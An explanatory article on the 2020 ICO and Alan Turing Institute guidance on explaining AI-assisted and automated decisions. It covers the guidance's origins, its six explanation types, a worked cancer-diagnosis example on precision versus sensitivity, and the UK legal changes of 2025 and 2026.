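In May 2020, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which tells UK organisations to explain both solely automated decisions and those in which a person uses an AI system's output. The second group includes a loan officer's decision to refuse an applicant after looking at her score. The right that the CJEU recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not help that applicant. The guidance runs to more than 130 pages, with separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers.

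### Project ExplAIn and the citizens' juries

The guidance originated in an independent review of how to grow the UK's AI industry, which Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti published in October 2017. To encourage organisations to adopt AI, they recommended that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The government gave the two bodies this task in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018.

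The ICO and the Turing named the work Project ExplAIn. They held roundtables with industry and citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before giving their views. In *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, the ICO's summary of its interim report, Hubbard (2019) reports that the strongest message was the importance of context. Jurors thought explanations more important in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare. In the first two areas, they wanted to challenge decisions, learn from them and check that they had been treated fairly. In healthcare, they cared more about whether a decision was accurate than why it was made.

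Young, Hansen and colleagues (2019), writing in *AI Update* for the law firm Covington & Burling, reported that some jurors thought a doctor might need the explanation more than the patient. Others worried that an explanation might be too complex, or might come when the person could not take it in. But the jurors were discussing scenarios, and a patient who has received a wrong diagnosis may want reasons more than a juror would expect.

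Jurors expected an explanation from an AI system's operator only where they would expect one from a human decision-maker. Some participants in the industry roundtables wanted a higher standard for AI, because humans sometimes misrepresent their reasons to benefit themselves or placate the listener. Most roundtable participants were confident that they had the technical ability to explain AI decisions. They were more concerned about cost, trade secrets and people who might use an explanation to game the system.

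The ICO had planned to publish the final guidance in autumn 2019, but it appeared on 20 May 2020. The interim report had proposed three principles: transparency, accountability and attention to context. The final text added a fourth, that organisations should reflect on how their systems affect individuals and society.

### Legal duties, the ICO's reading and good practice

The ICO took the view that Articles 15 and 22 imply a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions. It reasoned that a person could not properly express a view or contest the result without one. The Working Party had read Article 15 more narrowly. The CJEU's 2025 ruling supports the ICO's conclusion, although CJEU rulings made after 2020 do not bind UK courts.

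For AI-assisted decisions, the ICO could not rely on Article 22. It turned instead to three general principles that apply to any use of personal data:

- **Fairness:** deciding about people without some form of explanation may limit their autonomy, which is "unlikely to be fair".
- **Transparency:** an organisation is unlikely to be transparent if it does not tell people how and why it made a decision about them.
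- **Accountability:** an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it treated a person fairly, and one way is to explain the decision and keep a record of the explanation.

The ICO concluded that data protection law "still expects you to explain" any AI-assisted decision that uses personal data. This goes further than the jurors, who did not expect reasons for every decision, and further than the ICO's argument supports. "Some form of explanation" could mean general information about the system, and an organisation could demonstrate accountability in other ways, such as an audit. None of the three principles determines how specific the reasons for a loan refusal have to be.

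The boundary between the two kinds of decision is also unclear. In the same passage, the ICO described the specific rules as covering decisions made "without any human involvement", then contrasted these with decisions that have *meaningful* human involvement. If an employee approves every recommendation without reading the file, the resulting decisions fit neither description, but they are solely automated under the Working Party guidelines.

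| | Solely automated decision with significant effects | AI-assisted decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Law in 2020** | Meaningful information about the logic involved, human intervention, a way to contest the decision | Fair, transparent and accountable use of personal data |
| **ICO's reading of the law** | An explanation of the decision afterwards | An explanation that includes how the AI output informed the human's judgement |
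| **Good practice** | Six types of explanation, four principles, six tasks | The same |

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute said that the guidance is not a statutory code. An organisation may leave out one of the six types of explanation, as long as the remaining explanation meets the GDPR's requirements.

### Six types of explanation

The ICO and the Turing divided each type of explanation into a process-based explanation, which covers how an organisation designed and governed its system, and an outcome-based explanation, which covers a single result. The table summarises *What goes into an explanation?*, a chapter of the guidance.

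| Type | Process-based content | Outcome-based content |
|---|---|---|
| **Rationale** | How the organisation chose and built a model that it can explain | Which factors led to this result, in plain language and applied to the person's circumstances |
| **Responsibility** | Who is accountable at each stage, including outside suppliers | Strictly none, but the organisation should say how to get a human review, how long it takes and what the reviewer will consider |
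| **Data** | Where the training and test data came from, and how the organisation checked their quality | Which data it used for this decision, and their sources |
| **Fairness** | Measures against bias, and the results of fairness tests | How the fairness criteria applied in this case, and how similar people fared |
| **Safety and performance** | How the organisation measures and monitors accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Assurance that the system worked reliably in this case, with test results and their uncertainty |
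| **Impact** | How the organisation assessed the effects on people and society, and how it will monitor them | What the possible results mean for the person, and how different behaviour might have changed the result |

The ICO placed counterfactuals under "impact", although a refused loan applicant would probably look for them under "rationale". A lender that prioritises the rationale could therefore overlook the kind of explanation that the CJEU later suggested for profiling.

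The fairness explanation can include a different counterfactual, which asks whether someone with similar characteristics but another ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision. This test can miss indirect discrimination. On the earlier scorecard, which deducts points for a recent move, changing an applicant's ethnicity leaves her score the same, even if members of a minority move more often. The ICO separately advised designers to look for such hidden proxies, but an unchanged decision in the counterfactual does not show that they did.

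### Explaining an AI-assisted cancer diagnosis

Part 2 of the guidance divides the work into six tasks, and Annexe 1 uses a cancer diagnosis as its example. For a hospital whose doctors use AI to help diagnose cancer, the advice in Part 1 would apply to the tasks roughly as follows:

1. **Select priority explanations.** The hospital considers the setting, the effect on the patient, the type of data, the urgency and the audience. Patients cannot easily change biological data, and may mainly want to know what the diagnosis means for them and whether the system is reliable. The hospital would therefore give priority to the impact and the safety and performance explanations.
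2. **Collect and prepare the data.** It records where the training data came from, who selected them and how it dealt with errors. It also checks that the data represent the patients it will diagnose.
3. **Build a system that can supply explanations.** It chooses a model and makes sure that staff can find out which features influenced a result.
4. **Translate the result into reasons.** It turns a statistical output into plain language and relates it to the patient's own circumstances.
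5. **Prepare the doctors.** They learn the system's error rates and limits, so that they neither rely on it too much nor dismiss it without good reason.
6. **Present the explanation.** The hospital can explain the possible consequences before the diagnosis. Afterwards, the patient should learn how the AI output contributed to the doctor's judgement and whom to ask for a review.

In the third task, the hospital may want to use a black-box model, whose workings people cannot readily follow. The ICO and the Turing did not rule this out, but the hospital should ask whether the model is interpretable enough given its effect on patients, and whether any supplementary tools for explaining it give meaningful and accurate information. It should also be able to justify its choice and show evidence that it considered these questions.

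The second condition is harder to satisfy. If such tools are less accurate for unusual cases, as Edwards and Veale warned, a plausible explanation of a rare cancer could be wrong about what the model did. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, so two hospitals could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The advice on performance also contains a mistake that matters for a cancer diagnosis. As an example of how to measure accuracy, the ICO suggests "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives". Precision is the share of flagged patients who have cancer. Raising it reduces false alarms but can increase false negatives, which are missed cancers. To limit missed cancers, a hospital needs a system with high sensitivity, meaning one that finds a large share of all cancers.

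Suppose a hospital tests a system on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. It tries a strict setting, which flags only the clearest cases, and a cautious one:

| | Strict setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients flagged** | 50 | 180 |
| **Cancers found** | 48 | 95 |
| **Cancers missed** | 52 | 5 |
| **Precision** | 96% | 53% |
| **Sensitivity** | 48% | 95% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 94.6% | 91.0% |

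A hospital that maximised precision would choose the strict setting and miss more than half of the cancers. It could still truthfully tell patients that the system was right in 94.6% of cases. The ICO says that a performance explanation may include sensitivity, but a patient who saw only the overall accuracy would be wrongly reassured.

### Reassurance in place of reasons

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute listed reassurance as a purpose of the data, safety and performance, and impact explanations, and trust as the first purpose of the fairness explanation. They also presented trust as a business benefit that could give an organisation an edge over its competitors, but cited no study to support this. The published jury findings cover what people want to know, not whether an explanation makes them trust a system or whether they should trust it.

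A fairness or safety explanation also depends on the organisation having done the work it describes. The ICO and the Turing advised organisations to tell people "that the decision is not discriminatory" to show that they comply with the Equality Act 2010. A lender, for example, can honestly say this only if it has looked for discrimination and dealt with what it found. The applicant sees the lender's account of its tests but usually cannot repeat them.

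Organisations also choose which explanations to put first. Where fairness or physical wellbeing is central, the ICO and the Turing suggested that the right types of explanation could reassure people "without having to dive deeply into the complexity of the system's rationale". A lender could take this as permission to send a refused applicant a summary of its bias tests, an accuracy figure and a contact address without telling her why it refused her. Such disclosure can become transparency-washing, which makes an organisation look accountable without changing its conduct. It would also be an example of Edwards and Veale's "transparency fallacy".

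Other passages in the guidance count against that approach. Organisations should explain the basic rationale and responsibility even for low-impact decisions such as product recommendations. They will often do well to prioritise the rationale when a decision depends on behaviour that a person can change, such as spending. Explanations should be truthful and meaningful. A lender that sent only reassurance would therefore be following the guidance selectively. But this advice is good practice, so the applicant can rely on it only where a legal duty requires the same thing.

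The guidance also leaves organisations considerable freedom to withhold details. A lender that wants to protect a trade secret can limit what it says about the weights of different factors, provided it justifies and documents the decision. The CJEU later ruled that an authority or court has to decide such conflicts. The ICO and the Turing were stricter about withholding details to stop people gaming the system. An organisation should be as open as possible by default and remove only what it needs to, with more room for secrecy in areas such as fraud detection.

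### What 56 organisations told the ICO

During the guidance's first year, the ICO consulted 56 organisations that use AI in decisions about their customers, including small firms, public bodies and established technology companies. Hackston (2021), writing for the ICO in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, reported that the feedback was positive and that the organisations found the guidance clearly defined what an explainable system needs.

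They also found it too long and thought parts of it suited large organisations better than small firms without the technical staff to build or support an AI system. The ICO published a separate summary, referred small firms to its online advice and promised to add case studies.

Hackston concluded that the guidance was having "a material impact" among the participants. However, the consultation covered only the organisations that give explanations, so it provides no evidence that the people who receive them understood decisions better or managed to overturn any.

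### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and the draft guidance of 2026

*Briefing* (Delli Santi, 2025), written for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, urged Parliament to extend the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions, including those assisted by AI. Parliament kept the rights limited to solely automated decisions and relaxed the restrictions on making them.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026:

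- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement.
- **Article 22B** restricts such decisions mainly where they use sensitive data.
- **Article 22C** requires organisations to give people information about significant decisions, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- **Article 22D** lets the government define meaningful human involvement and add to the safeguards.

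A lender that uses no sensitive data therefore no longer needs a contract, consent or a special law before it automates refusals. The ICO called the result "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. This arrangement resembles the scheme CIPL proposed for the EU in 2017.

None of the four articles mentions an explanation, but the ICO derives one from the duty to give information. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its March 2026 draft guidance, an organisation must give a concise rationale for the decision about the specific person. Repeating a privacy notice is not enough. A borrower who is refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. The lender must explain this without being asked, whereas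 under Article 15 she would have to request it.

Under the draft, an organisation "must" provide a rationale, but the rationale only "should" include the factors that contributed to the decision. A lender probably could not give a useful rationale without those factors.

The ICO's *Technology* page gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version of the guidance on AI and automated decisions. On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from the Information Commission’s Office dated 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming.

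Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter expects it in 2027 (*The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which gives it more weight than the 2020 guidance.

The ICO still had the 2020 guidance online in July 2026, with a notice that the new Act was in force. In the guidance, the ICO and the Turing Institute argue that a right to explanation is implicit in Articles 15 and 22, but Article 22 is no longer in UK law. Article 22C provides a more direct basis for solely automated decisions. But an applicant refused by a loan officer who used a score still has to rely on the general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability.
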